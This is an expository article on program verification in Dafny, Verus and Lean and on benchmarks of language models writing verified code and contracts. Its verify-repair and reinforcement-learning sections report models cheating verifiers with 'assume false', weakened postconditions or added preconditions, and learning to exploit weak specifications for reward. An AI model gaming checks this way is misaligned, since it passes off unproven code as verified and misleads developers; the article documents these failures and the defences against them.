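This is false. If the opening balance is 100 and the list is 70, 50, 20, then on the second pass the current balance r is 30 and A[i] is 50. Since 50 is less than 100, the code subtracts it and gets −20, but `Run` gives 30. Dafny reports that it couldn't prove that the loop maintains the second invariant. The invariant still holds at the start and implies the postcondition at the end, and the loop terminates, so those checks succeed. The error message therefore points to the loop body.

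A property test would instead report a small input on which the program fails. Dafny can also produce a counterexample on request, but the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual* warns that it may not break the assertion and that developers should treat it as a hint. For debugging, the manual recommends the calculation above, in which the developer copies the failing assertion to just before the previous statement, adjusts it by the assignment rule, and repeats until the mistake becomes obvious.

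### Callers see only the contract

Dafny checks each method separately, so when it checks code that calls `ApplyWithdrawals`, it doesn't look at the loop inside that method. According to Leino's lecture notes, the translation replaces a call with four steps: evaluate the arguments, assert the precondition, give the result an arbitrary value, and assume the postcondition.

For example, a caller that needs to know that the account isn't overdrawn can write:

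```dafny
var r := ApplyWithdrawals(balance, amounts);
NeverOverdrawn(balance, amounts);
assert r >= 0;
```

The contract guarantees that r = Run(balance, amounts), and the lemma shows that this value isn't negative. Without the lemma call, the assertion fails to verify because its proof needs induction, which Z3 doesn't perform here.

This arrangement suits code that an agent keeps rewriting. The agent can replace the loop with something faster, and if the new body meets the old contract, nobody has to check the callers again. If the agent hasn't changed the contract, a reviewer can read the contract and `Run` and skip the loop.

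The drawback is that when Dafny checks a caller, it can't use anything the contract leaves out. If the `ensures` line guaranteed only that `r` is at least 0, Dafny couldn't prove in the caller that the final balance is 10, even though the loop computes exactly that. If the account were an object in memory, the contract would also need a `modifies` line listing the objects the method may change. Dafny doesn't let a method change any existing object that isn't listed, so it can assume in the caller that other accounts stay the same.

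Functions are different. By default, callers can see the body of `Run`, which is what makes it useful as a specification.

### When a proof fails

A failed proof means that Dafny couldn't establish the claim, but the code may still be correct. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026), which describes using Claude to build proofs for 37 algorithms, lists four possible causes of failure: the claim is false, an invariant is too weak, the solver lacks a fact, or the problem contains more information than the solver can handle.

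The comparison with the opening balance is an example of a false claim. Deleting the second invariant would instead leave the loop with too weak an invariant. Dafny could then establish only that `r` is an integer after the loop, so it couldn't prove the postcondition, even though the code hasn't changed.

A missing fact is harder to spot. Suppose an agent adds a harmless extra test:

```dafny
if amounts[i] <= balance && amounts[i] <= r {
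```

The results are the same as before. The balance only falls, so a withdrawal larger than the opening balance is also larger than the current one. But Dafny rejects this version. When a withdrawal exceeds the opening balance, Z3 has to prove that it also exceeds `r`, which requires the fact that `r` is at most `balance`. That follows from the definition of `Run`, but only by induction over the list. Adding `invariant r <= balance` lets the proof succeed. The new invariant relies on the precondition that every amount is positive, which the original proof never used. Dafny has an option that warns about such unused assumptions.

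Developers can save time by testing a claim before they try to prove it. Wesselink and colleagues run a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs and check each proposed invariant during the run. An invariant that is false in any state the program reaches can't be proved. Their tool also alters the reached states slightly, keeps those that still satisfy the invariant, and runs the next piece of code from each one. If the result breaks the invariant, the invariant isn't inductive and needs strengthening, like `AtMostOnce` in the TLA+ model. In seven cases where all their techniques for helping the solver had failed, this check showed that the statements were false.

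### Proofs that break after small edits

Sometimes a proof that used to work fails after a small, correct edit. The manual calls such proofs brittle. No algorithm can settle every formula in the logic that Dafny uses, so Z3 searches with rules of thumb and some random choices. It may miss a proof that exists or run out of time.

A recursive definition such as `Run` could keep Z3 searching forever. Dafny passes the definition to Z3 as a statement about all balances and all lists. Z3 can't try every list, so it applies the statement only where a matching term appears, such as `Run(b, A[..i+1])`. The result contains another use of `Run`, on a shorter list, which matches again. Dafny limits how often this can happen.

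A large method may involve hundreds of statements about all lists, all objects or all positions. One new assertion can introduce terms that match many of these statements and lead Z3 through a long series of useless steps. Even renaming a variable can change the order of Z3's search. The order affects whether Z3 finds a proof in time, but not whether the proof is valid.

Dafny can look for this problem before it causes a failure. The command `dafny measure-complexity` repeats each proof with different random choices, variable names and orderings, and records how much work Z3 does. If the amount varies widely, the proof is likely to break later. The manual recommends keeping the standard deviation below 20% of the average, and perhaps as low as 5%.

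The usual remedy is to give Z3 less information at a time. A developer can move a difficult fact into a lemma, which Z3 proves separately from the surrounding method, or hide a definition except where the proof needs it. Wesselink and colleagues' proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyses paths through a graph, still had 36 timeouts when they hid only some of the definitions. When they hid all of them and supplied each necessary fact through a lemma, the timeouts disappeared and Z3's work fell by about 93%.

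Checking each assertion separately also helps in some cases. For one version of the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, it cut Z3's work from 113.2 million units to 5.2 million. But for the main method of Borůvka's algorithm, Z3 ran out of memory on the separate checks until the researchers hid part of the context. Assertions that pass separately can also fail when Dafny checks them together, which it does by default. An agent that tests only one part of a proof at a time can therefore finish with a file that doesn't verify.

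### Verus, Lean and Rocq

Verus applies the same approach to Rust, which many engineers already use for operating systems and other low-level software. The developer writes preconditions, postconditions, invariants and ghost code in an extended form of Rust, and Verus sends the proof obligations to Z3. Rust restricts which parts of a program may change a piece of data, which simplifies many proofs about memory. As in Dafny, the developer occasionally has to add hints, and errors point to the line whose condition Z3 couldn't prove. Verus proofs can also break after small edits because they rely on Z3.

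Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) are proof assistants. The author writes the proof step by step, usually with commands called tactics, and a small core program checks the result. In Lean, the proof that the account is never overdrawn could look like this, with the most recent withdrawal first in the list:

```lean
def run (b : Int) : List Int → Int
  | [] => b
  | a :: earlier =>
      if a ≤ run b earlier then run b earlier - a
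      else run b earlier

theorem never_overdrawn (b : Int) (h : 0 ≤ b) (l : List Int) :
    0 ≤ run b l := by
  induction l with
  | nil => simpa [run] using h
  | cons a earlier ih =>
      simp only [run]
      split <;> omega
```

The author chooses induction on the list. For the empty list, the result is the opening balance, which is non-negative by assumption `h`. For a longer list, the author expands the definition of `run`, splits the proof into the two cases of the `if`, and calls `omega`, an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic. The induction hypothesis, `ih`, covers the earlier withdrawals.

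If someone deletes the last line, Lean reports an unsolved goal and prints the exact statement that remains to be proved, along with the facts available at that point, including `ih`. This is more informative than a message that Dafny couldn't prove an invariant, and a person or a model can use it to choose the next step. However, somebody has to choose the steps. Wesselink and colleagues note that proof assistants generally need more explicit proofs than Dafny, although they offer automation too.

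Leino's 2010 paper illustrates the difference with the Schorr–Waite algorithm, which marks every reachable node in a graph and keeps track of its path by temporarily reversing the graph's links. His Dafny program, including its complete specification and invariants, had about 120 lines, and the verifier checked it in less than five seconds. The shortest earlier machine-checked version he knew of used 400 lines of proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant. The comparison comes from Dafny's designer and covers only one algorithm. The Dafny version still took him several days, partly because he had to add features to the language.

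## Language models as authors of verified code

Much of the work of proving a program correct consists of reading the verifier's error, deciding whether the code is wrong or the solver lacks a fact, editing the file, and running the verifier again. Language models now do this well enough that finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle for short algorithmic programs. Their scores depend heavily on what they are given to start with and how many attempts they get, and headline figures often omit one or the other.

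### The verify-repair loop

Most systems that pair a model with a verifier use some version of the same loop. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, describe a simple one:

1. A script builds a prompt from the specification, with blanks for the parts that the model has to write.
2. The model fills in the blanks, and the script inserts its text into the original file.
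3. The script searches the new text for ways of bypassing the proof.
4. The verifier checks the complete file.
5. If both checks pass, the loop stops and reports success. Otherwise the next prompt contains the failed file and the error messages, and the model tries again.
6. After a fixed number of tries, usually five in this study, the loop stops and reports failure.

Suppose a model has to write the body of `ApplyWithdrawals`. Its first try has a correct loop, but the only invariant is `0 <= i <= |amounts|`, so Dafny can't prove the postcondition. The second try adds the invariant that `r` equals `Run(balance, amounts[..i])`. Dafny still fails, because Z3 lacks the two equalities between lists. The third try states them as assertions, and the file verifies with the executable code unchanged from the first try.

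The third step is necessary because a verifier accepts any assumption in the file. If the model writes `assume false` at the top of the method, everything after it becomes provable, including a wrong balance. Changing the postcondition to `true` also lets incorrect code pass. Models do try such cheats, and Bursuc and colleagues based some of their checks on ones they had seen during their experiments.

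### Three different tasks

People use "verified code generation" for tasks of very different difficulty. For the account, they would look like this:

| Task | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | The contract, `Run` and the finished loop | The invariants, assertions and lemmas |
| Vericoding | The contract and `Run` | The loop and its proof |
| End to end | The bank's request in English | The contract, the loop and the proof |

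In the first two tasks, somebody has already decided what happens to a withdrawal that doesn't fit. The specification may also contain much of the solution. `Run` is nearly an algorithm, and a model could easily turn it into ordinary code.

### Adding a proof to finished code

The standard test of annotation is *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of 782 Dafny programs with about 53,000 lines of code. *DafnyBench* removes the invariants and assertions from working programs and requires models to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the file. The table also includes results from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a more elaborate verify-repair loop.

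| Model | Tries per program | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | several | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | several | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 at medium effort, 2026 | 1 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 1 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 at medium effort in AxDafny, 2026 | up to 20 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in AxDafny, 2026 | up to 20 | 93% |

GPT-5.5 did worse with a single try than a model from 2024 that could retry. Comparisons that ignore the number of tries can therefore be badly misleading.

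The 96% figure also cited for 2025 comes from Bursuc and colleagues and counts every program that at least one of their models solved, although some models ran on only part of the set. The best single model reached 89%. Breen and colleagues claim that AxDafny improves by 6.5 percentage points on an earlier system that scored 86.2%, but its improvement over Opus 4.1 is about 3.5 points.

For a while, proofs about Rust programs looked much harder. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 competitive-programming problems with specifications and proofs for Verus, a Rust verifier. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models tested, produced an accepted proof for only 13.8% of the problems.

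Newer models have exceeded that figure. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, which added 527 to 1,777 lines. The model proved 49 of the 50 within ten tries each. It proved 18 of the 50 (36%) on the first try, a higher rate than GPT-5.5 had achieved on the whole benchmark.

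The same team had already proved all the problems in Lean. Their tool restates each Verus specification, translates it and the Rust code into Lean, and turns the result into one or more theorems. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes each. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, but the agents could run Lean on drafts as often as they liked between official checks, so this isn't a first-try success rate.

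Serbanuta and colleagues work for a company that sells verification, and they were testing the company's own tool. Lean's kernel checked every proof, which removes most of the room for a biased result, but a sceptic would still have to check the translation. The team could run 105 of the translated programs to completion on the benchmark's tests, and their output matched that of the Rust programs in all 19,555 cases.

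They also tried nine models on ten of the theorems, at five levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all ten at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort and above. Ten theorems is a small sample, but the difference between the two Haiku models is large.

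### Writing code to a given specification

Bursuc and colleagues call the second task vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from a loose description in English. Their benchmark, published in September 2025, has 12,504 specifications in three languages. They tested nine models on the specifications that passed quality checks. The table leaves out 4,006 Lean problems, which the researchers reported separately because the specifications were weaker.

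| Language | Specifications | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column. To match them, a developer would have to run all nine models on every problem, for up to 45 tries.

The researchers offer several reasons for the gap between languages. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but a Verus proof must account for Rust's fixed-size integers. If the account stored its balance in 32 bits, for example, the proof would have to show that no deposit could push it past 2,147,483,647. Verus is also newer, so models have seen less of it. The Lean code that models had trained on was mostly mathematics, not programs. A person writing a Lean proof sees what is left to prove after every step,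 while these models saw it at most five times per problem.

The problems also differ across the three columns. Models translated many specifications from one language to another, and some translations changed the meaning. Adding English descriptions to Dafny and Verus translations of 157 problems from *VERINA*, a Lean benchmark, brought no significant improvement. Longer solutions failed more often, but specification length was a weak predictor of failure.

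Later results support the explanation about feedback. The Lean problems included 161 from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which is based on HumanEval, a well-known set of small Python exercises. All nine models together solved 8.1% of these. Within a year, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) gave the same specifications to coding agents that could query Lean while they worked. GPT-5.4 wrote and proved programs for 105 of the 161 (65%), Claude Opus 4.6 for 104, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 for 77. The models had also improved, so this doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, but the 27% for Lean is clearly out of date.

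Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, kept the model fixed and changed only the procedure around it. One version repaired the whole Lean proof directly. Another split the proof into smaller goals, used Lean's feedback on each, and revised the proof in a separate step. Success on a pilot set rose from 46.2% to 69.2%. On *VERINA*, the second version solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved problems.

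### AxDafny and harder problems

Many of the problems in these benchmarks are textbook exercises. Breen and colleagues wanted harder ones, so they built LCB-Pro-Dafny by translating 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny specifications. The model receives each problem in English along with its specification, and has to write the program and its proof.

In AxDafny, a model called the proposer writes a complete Dafny file for each problem. A script checks that all the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses are still there and rejects constructs such as `assume`. Dafny then tries to verify the file, and another model checks for cheats that the script can't detect, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true. If any check fails, the proposer tries again, up to 20 attempts in total. It receives its previous attempt in full and a page of notes on earlier ones, which a model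 rewrites after every attempt.

A file could satisfy the rule about clauses by keeping every original clause, but still add `requires amounts == []` to the account method. A program that does nothing would then verify. The reviewing model has to catch such additions.

| Difficulty | Problems | GPT-5.5, one try | AxDafny, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13% | 75% |
| Medium | 100 | 14% | 52% |
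| Hard | 50 | 4% | 28% |
| All | 250 | 11.6% | 56.4% |

It would be easy to credit this improvement to the error messages, but some of it must come from simply trying more often. If every problem had an 11.6% chance of success per try and the tries were independent, 20 blind tries would solve

1 − 0.884²⁰ ≈ 92%

of them. Real problems differ, and some would defeat any number of blind tries, so the true figure would be much lower. The study doesn't report one. A run with 20 fresh attempts and no feedback would show how much the messages and notes contribute.

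The choice of model matters too. AxDafny verified 86 of the 100 easy problems with GPT-5.5 at medium effort, 77 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75 with GPT-5.5 at low effort and 52 with Claude Opus 4.5. The low-effort result equals the one in the table, so GPT-5.5 at medium effort would probably verify more than 56.4% of all 250 problems.

Most of the improvement came within five tries when the model only had to annotate finished code, but later tries continued to help when it also had to write the program. GPT-5.5's score on DafnyBench rose from 88.9% to 92.0% when it could add its own lemmas, which suggests that freedom to restructure the proof also helps.

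The researchers then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran them on the contest's original tests. Of the 75 solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, but only 6 of the 52 solutions to medium problems did. Of the programs that failed, 83 ran out of time, 6 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer.

The contracts generally set no speed requirements, so the loop rewarded whatever was easiest to prove. An account program could satisfy its contract even if it recalculated the balance from the first withdrawal at every step through the list. On a list of 100,000 withdrawals, that takes about five billion steps instead of 100,000. The Python code Dafny generates is also slow, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

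### Starting from an English request

In the end-to-end task, the model also writes the contract, so the benchmark needs a way to check that the contract is right. CLEVER keeps a reference specification hidden from the model. The model must write its own specification, prove in Lean that the two are equivalent, and then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. *VERINA* (2025) objects that this assumes the reference is sound and complete, which can't be guaranteed in practice.

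In the original CLEVER experiments, the best systems completed 1 of the 161 problems within a 600-second limit. The agents that Sosso and colleagues tested completed up to 59. The same agents could prove programs correct for about 105 problems, so writing a specification equivalent to the reference had become the harder part.

One reason is that English often allows several readings, as the bank's original request did. If a model's specification has the program stop at the first withdrawal that doesn't fit, but the hidden reference has it skip that withdrawal and continue, CLEVER counts the model's specification as a failure. The larger reason is that half of the references contained arguable errors.

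The researchers therefore also let the agents prove programs against their own specifications. Claude completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems, counting only those where its specification was an acceptable reading of the English. The agents judged this themselves, although the researchers inspected Claude's output. So 59 probably understates what the agents could do, and 151 may somewhat overstate it.

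VeriContest scores specifications by running them on correct and incorrect outputs. Its results for GPT-5.5 show where the failures occurred:

| Task | Success on the first try |
|---|---|
| Code from English | 97.5% |
| Specification from English | 57.2% |
| Proof for given code and specification | 13.8% |
| All three from English | 6.8% |

If success on the first three tasks were independent, the model would complete all three 7.7% of the time (0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138), close to the actual 6.8%. Xie and colleagues concluded that specifications and proofs were both bottlenecks. If another model had the same skill at code and specifications but could prove everything, as Opus 5.5 roughly can on these problems, it would complete all three about 56% of the time by the same calculation. Nearly all the remaining failures would come from specifications.

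(These are the benchmark's revised figures. An earlier version, which Serbanuta and colleagues quote, had 48.3% for specifications and 5.3% for the whole task.)

In the study by Wesselink and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 started from algorithms published in research articles. The models rewrote each algorithm as precise pseudocode, listed the ambiguities they had found, and proposed a contract. A person reviewed all of this and locked the contract along with every definition it used, because weakening a definition like `Run` would weaken the contract without changing its text. The models then generated the code and worked on the proof, and any later change to the contract needed a person's approval.

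The 37 verified programs came to 74,539 lines of Dafny. The largest, at 9,731 lines, was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which checks whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two nodes. The researchers know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up nodes in a graph, the person only chose the problem and watched progress, though the model could draw on an existing proof in Isabelle.

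According to the log, 19 of the algorithms went from the first version of the pseudocode to the first successful proof in one day. Others took months. The proof for biconnected components took 123 days and was stalled for part of that time, until the team added tools to measure which obligations overloaded the solver. One target was still unfinished at the time of writing, with 16,658 lines of Dafny so far. The study had no comparison with people working alone, so it can't show how much time the model saved.

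### Using the verifier as a reward

All the systems described so far use models without training them further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifier can score the attempts, but its pass-or-fail result alone gives a weak signal, because the usual method compares several attempts at the same task. If all of them fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

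Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit instead. Before training on a task, they count how many proof obligations it has in each of five categories, such as postconditions, loop invariants and termination. If category c has N obligations and an attempt fails e of them, the attempt earns r = (N − e)/N for that category, or 0 if e is larger than N. The partial score Ω is a weighted average over the categories that occur:

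Ω = Σ w·r / Σ w

Suppose an annotation task has four obligations for invariants, one for the postcondition and one for termination. The weights for this task are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. An attempt that fails one invariant and the postcondition gets

Ω = (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.75 ≈ 0.57

whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give it 0, the same as a file full of nonsense. Fixing the count in advance stops the model from earning credit with an easy invariant such as `true`.

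The full reward adds 2 points for a complete proof. It subtracts 1 if the model changed the specification and 3 if it assumed something it was supposed to prove. Without penalties, a complete proof therefore scores at least 2 and a partial one scores between 0 and 1. A file that verifies only because of a weakened contract scores below both. The specification check requires an exact match, unlike AxDafny's rule, so it also catches an added precondition.

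The models were open-weight Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. On DafnyBench programs held back from training, with the code removed as well as the proof, the results were:

| Training | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 93.5% |

Training by imitation produced a lower score than no training. The reward with partial credit beat pass-or-fail by 22.5 points under otherwise identical settings, which is strong evidence that the diagnostics carry useful information. The final score also depends on a second model, trained only to write annotations, which tries to repair each submission. Without it, the score was 88.7%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/62, so the test set may have had as few as 62 programs, in which case a single program would change a score by 1.6 points.

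Ma and colleagues also trained on SWE-Proof, whose specifications describe fixes to real Python projects. The share of verified solutions rose from 56.3% to 100%. When the agent also had to submit the fix itself, the share of fixes that passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The proof is about a separate Python model of the relevant behaviour, so a correct proof doesn't guarantee a working fix.

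When a specification is weak, a verifier can reward a program that doesn't do what was intended. In one of Tan's experiments, reinforcement learning in Dafny raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Nothing in the verifier's output revealed this. After removing tasks with weak specifications and letting the model revise its work over several turns, Tan measured an increase from 9.7% to 31.1%.

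### What the scores measure

For ordinary code, a score based on 20 tries is a poor guide to what a developer would get, because somebody has to pick out the correct program. With verified code, the developer can use any of the 20 programs that passes the verifier, and the extra tries add only time and expense. A score based on many tries therefore reflects a real use of the tool, but only if the specification is strong. If it is weak, each extra try is another chance to find a program that meets the specification without doing what the developer needs.

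It is harder to rule out that models memorised published answers. DafnyBench draws partly on code from GitHub, and models may well have trained on the programs with their proofs intact. The algorithms that Wesselink and colleagues chose are famous, and the Verus proofs for VeriContest had been online for months when Opus 5.5 came out. The Lean version of VeriContest provides the best evidence against simple recall. No Lean proofs of those theorems existed, so the model couldn't have memorised them, though it might have remembered a useful invariant from the Verus proof. GPT-5.5's score of 55% on DafnyBench with one try also suggests that models don't just reproduce the published files.

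The problems are also small. DafnyBench programs average about 68 lines, and most solutions in the vericoding benchmark take fewer than 100. Xie and colleagues excluded problems that needed floating-point numbers or priority queues, as well as any that neither their agent nor an expert could prove within about 40 minutes, so a near-perfect score on the remaining problems is partly a result of that selection.

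Specifications of working software are longer. A typical one in SWE-Proof has 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench, and refers to project-specific concepts that textbooks don't explain. Serbanuta and colleagues proved every theorem in the benchmark, but they don't yet know how much of that success carries over to their customers' code, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

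## Specifications that are wrong, weak or empty

Dafny will accept an account program that takes all of a customer's money:

```dafny
method ApplyWithdrawals(balance: int, amounts: seq<int>)
  returns (r: int)
  requires balance >= 0
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The postcondition requires only that the new balance isn't negative, so code that sets the balance to 0 satisfies it. A customer who has 100 and withdraws nothing is left with a balance of 0. The proof is valid, but the postcondition is too weak because it allows many wrong balances as well as the right one.

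A specification is vacuous if wrong code satisfies it because the specification is too weak or its assumptions are impossible. This is one of several ways a contract can differ from what people wanted.

### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Example on the account | A wrong program that verifies |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | No `ensures` line | Any program that terminates without an error |
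| Weak postcondition | `ensures r >= 0` | Return 0 |
| Impossible assumptions | `requires balance < 0` next to `requires balance >= 0` | Any program that compiles |
| Over-strict contract | A precondition that the withdrawals add up to no more than the balance | Subtract every withdrawal without checking it |
| Right rule for the wrong request | `Run` stops at the first withdrawal that doesn't fit | Stop at 30 on the list 70, 50, 20 |

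Specifications often leave out a requirement because it seems too obvious to mention. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract allows the answer [9].

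A small mistake in a precondition can exclude almost every input and let a wrong program verify. Suppose each withdrawal has an identifier and the precondition should require all identifiers to differ. The author writes that the identifiers at positions i and j differ for all i and j, but forgets to exclude the case where i equals j. No identifier differs from itself, so only an empty list satisfies the precondition. A program that ignores the withdrawals and returns the opening balance then verifies. A check for contradictory preconditions wouldn't catch this mistake, because the empty list satisfies the precondition.

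Developers tend to notice an over-strict postcondition, because correct programs fail to verify. An over-strict precondition is harder to notice because it makes the proof easier. In the table's example, the precondition means the program never has to skip a withdrawal, so its author can leave out the check. Without the check, the program would return −40 for the list 70, 50, 20. Dafny checks that verified callers respect the precondition, but a web server written in another language can send any list.

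Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, show how small these mistakes can be. Their example asks for the first position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number is absent. Four plausible contracts all get it wrong:

- A precondition that each element is larger than the one before it excludes valid arrays with repeated numbers.
- A precondition that checks only the array's length admits unsorted arrays.
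- A postcondition that always requires a position in the array rejects −1, the right answer for an absent number.
- A postcondition that accepts any position holding the number allows 3 as the position of 20 in the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. The right answer is 1.

Let I be the set of input–output pairs that the request allows and F the set that the formal contract allows. The contract is right if F = I. If F contains pairs outside I, a verifier may accept a wrong program. If I contains pairs outside F, the contract rejects correct answers or omits some valid inputs. F is written as a formula that a machine can check, but I exists only in an English request and in people's heads.

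### Three meanings of "verified"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" percentage mixes up three properties:

- **Acceptance:** the verifier accepts the file.
- **Binding:** the postcondition refers to the specification.
- **Fidelity:** the specification captures what the user asked for.

Their test for binding applies to systems that keep the specification and the implementation in separate Dafny files. Suppose a method has the postcondition clauses E₁ to Eₙ. Let Preds(S) be the names of the functions and predicates in the specification file S, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that clause Eᵢ mentions. The method passes if

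n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i, ∃p ∈ Preds(S): p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

The test requires at least one clause to mention a function or predicate from the specification. If `Run` is in the specification file, `ensures r == Run(balance, amounts)` passes and `ensures r >= 0` fails. The test only inspects the program's structure, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds and doesn't need a solver.

The researchers devised this test after auditing an early version of their system, VCG. About 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the test. One had the postcondition `result >= 0` and an implementation that returned 0, like the account program above.

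They then applied the test to a system by Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula (2025), in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler turns into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced this system with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of Python exercises. The last two rows give percentages of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
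|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| With any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| With a postcondition bound to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. The likely reason is the example in the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied word for word from the original work. It shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements. Dafny checks an `expect` statement when the program runs, but assumes during the proof that it holds. For most of these programs, Dafny therefore proved only that the code terminates and doesn't make errors such as reading past the end of a list, not that the answers were right.

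Only 1,270 of the HumanEval programs passed an extended set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs (22%) failed. Vempaty and colleagues object to using the acceptance rate to describe the original system. They don't blame the system itself, which didn't request postconditions.

The researchers acknowledge that failing the binding test doesn't prove a contract is empty. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` is a good one for a method that doubles a number, but it fails because it mentions nothing from the specification file. The test also passes any always-true predicate that has a name. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of contracts that are meaningful, and 5.3% is a safer upper limit on that share, since a program without a postcondition can't have a proof that its answers are right.

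VCG now runs the binding test inside its verify-repair loop, so every program it counts as fully verified passes. The researchers compiled these programs to Rust and ran hidden tests:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A weak specification could explain these failures, but so could a fault in the translation to Rust, a wrong expected answer or a time limit. In the AxDafny experiment described earlier, every verified program that failed the contest tests ran out of time or memory. The 11.48% and 14.82% therefore don't measure how many specifications were wrong.

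Some programs also pass the tests despite a poor contract. The researchers applied VeriContest's precondition and postcondition checks to the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check, and the rest had contracts that were wrong or that the checks couldn't confirm.

### Contracts that models write

To measure how well models write contracts, Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark of 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The model reads a problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, but not the program itself.

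Some of the benchmark's test cases are Codeforces hacks, which are difficult inputs that contestants use to try to break each other's programs. If the site rejects a hack as an invalid input, a correct precondition must reject it too. If the attacked program gives a wrong answer, a correct postcondition must reject that answer for that input. Together, the hacks and the official tests provide more than 200 cases per problem on average. A contract counts as correct only if it correctly accepts or rejects all of them.

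| Model | Contracts that accept every valid case | Contracts that also reject every invalid case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

The gap between the columns comes from contracts that are too weak. Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's contracts accepted every right answer but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong answer. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their contracts didn't compile.

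The models could often solve problems that they specified wrongly. The researchers had Python solutions from GPT-5.3-Codex for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and 153 (82%) were correct. The faulty contracts left out guarantees about the input, accepted incorrect answers such as suboptimal rectangles, or rejected valid answers. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated postcondition about unions of intervals that rejected correct answers, while Opus 4.6 wrote a simpler one that was correct.

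GPT-5.3-Codex also missed many of the faults in its own contracts. When it reviewed the 191 faulty contracts that compiled, it marked 49 (26%) as correct.

These models date from early 2026, and newer ones are better at a related task. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how well models translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own single-attempt translations. The study's full criterion, which adds a second judge, rejects some faithful translations, so the newer models' true error rate may be below 17%, but that would still be far too high to skip checking the translated statements.

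### Mistakes that vanish in translation

Compiling is an especially weak test of a formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. The correct statement requires one point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point y. If the translator swaps "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement requires only that each y has some x where the function is at least as large. That version is trivially true, because x can be y, and it compiles and has a proof just as the correct one does.

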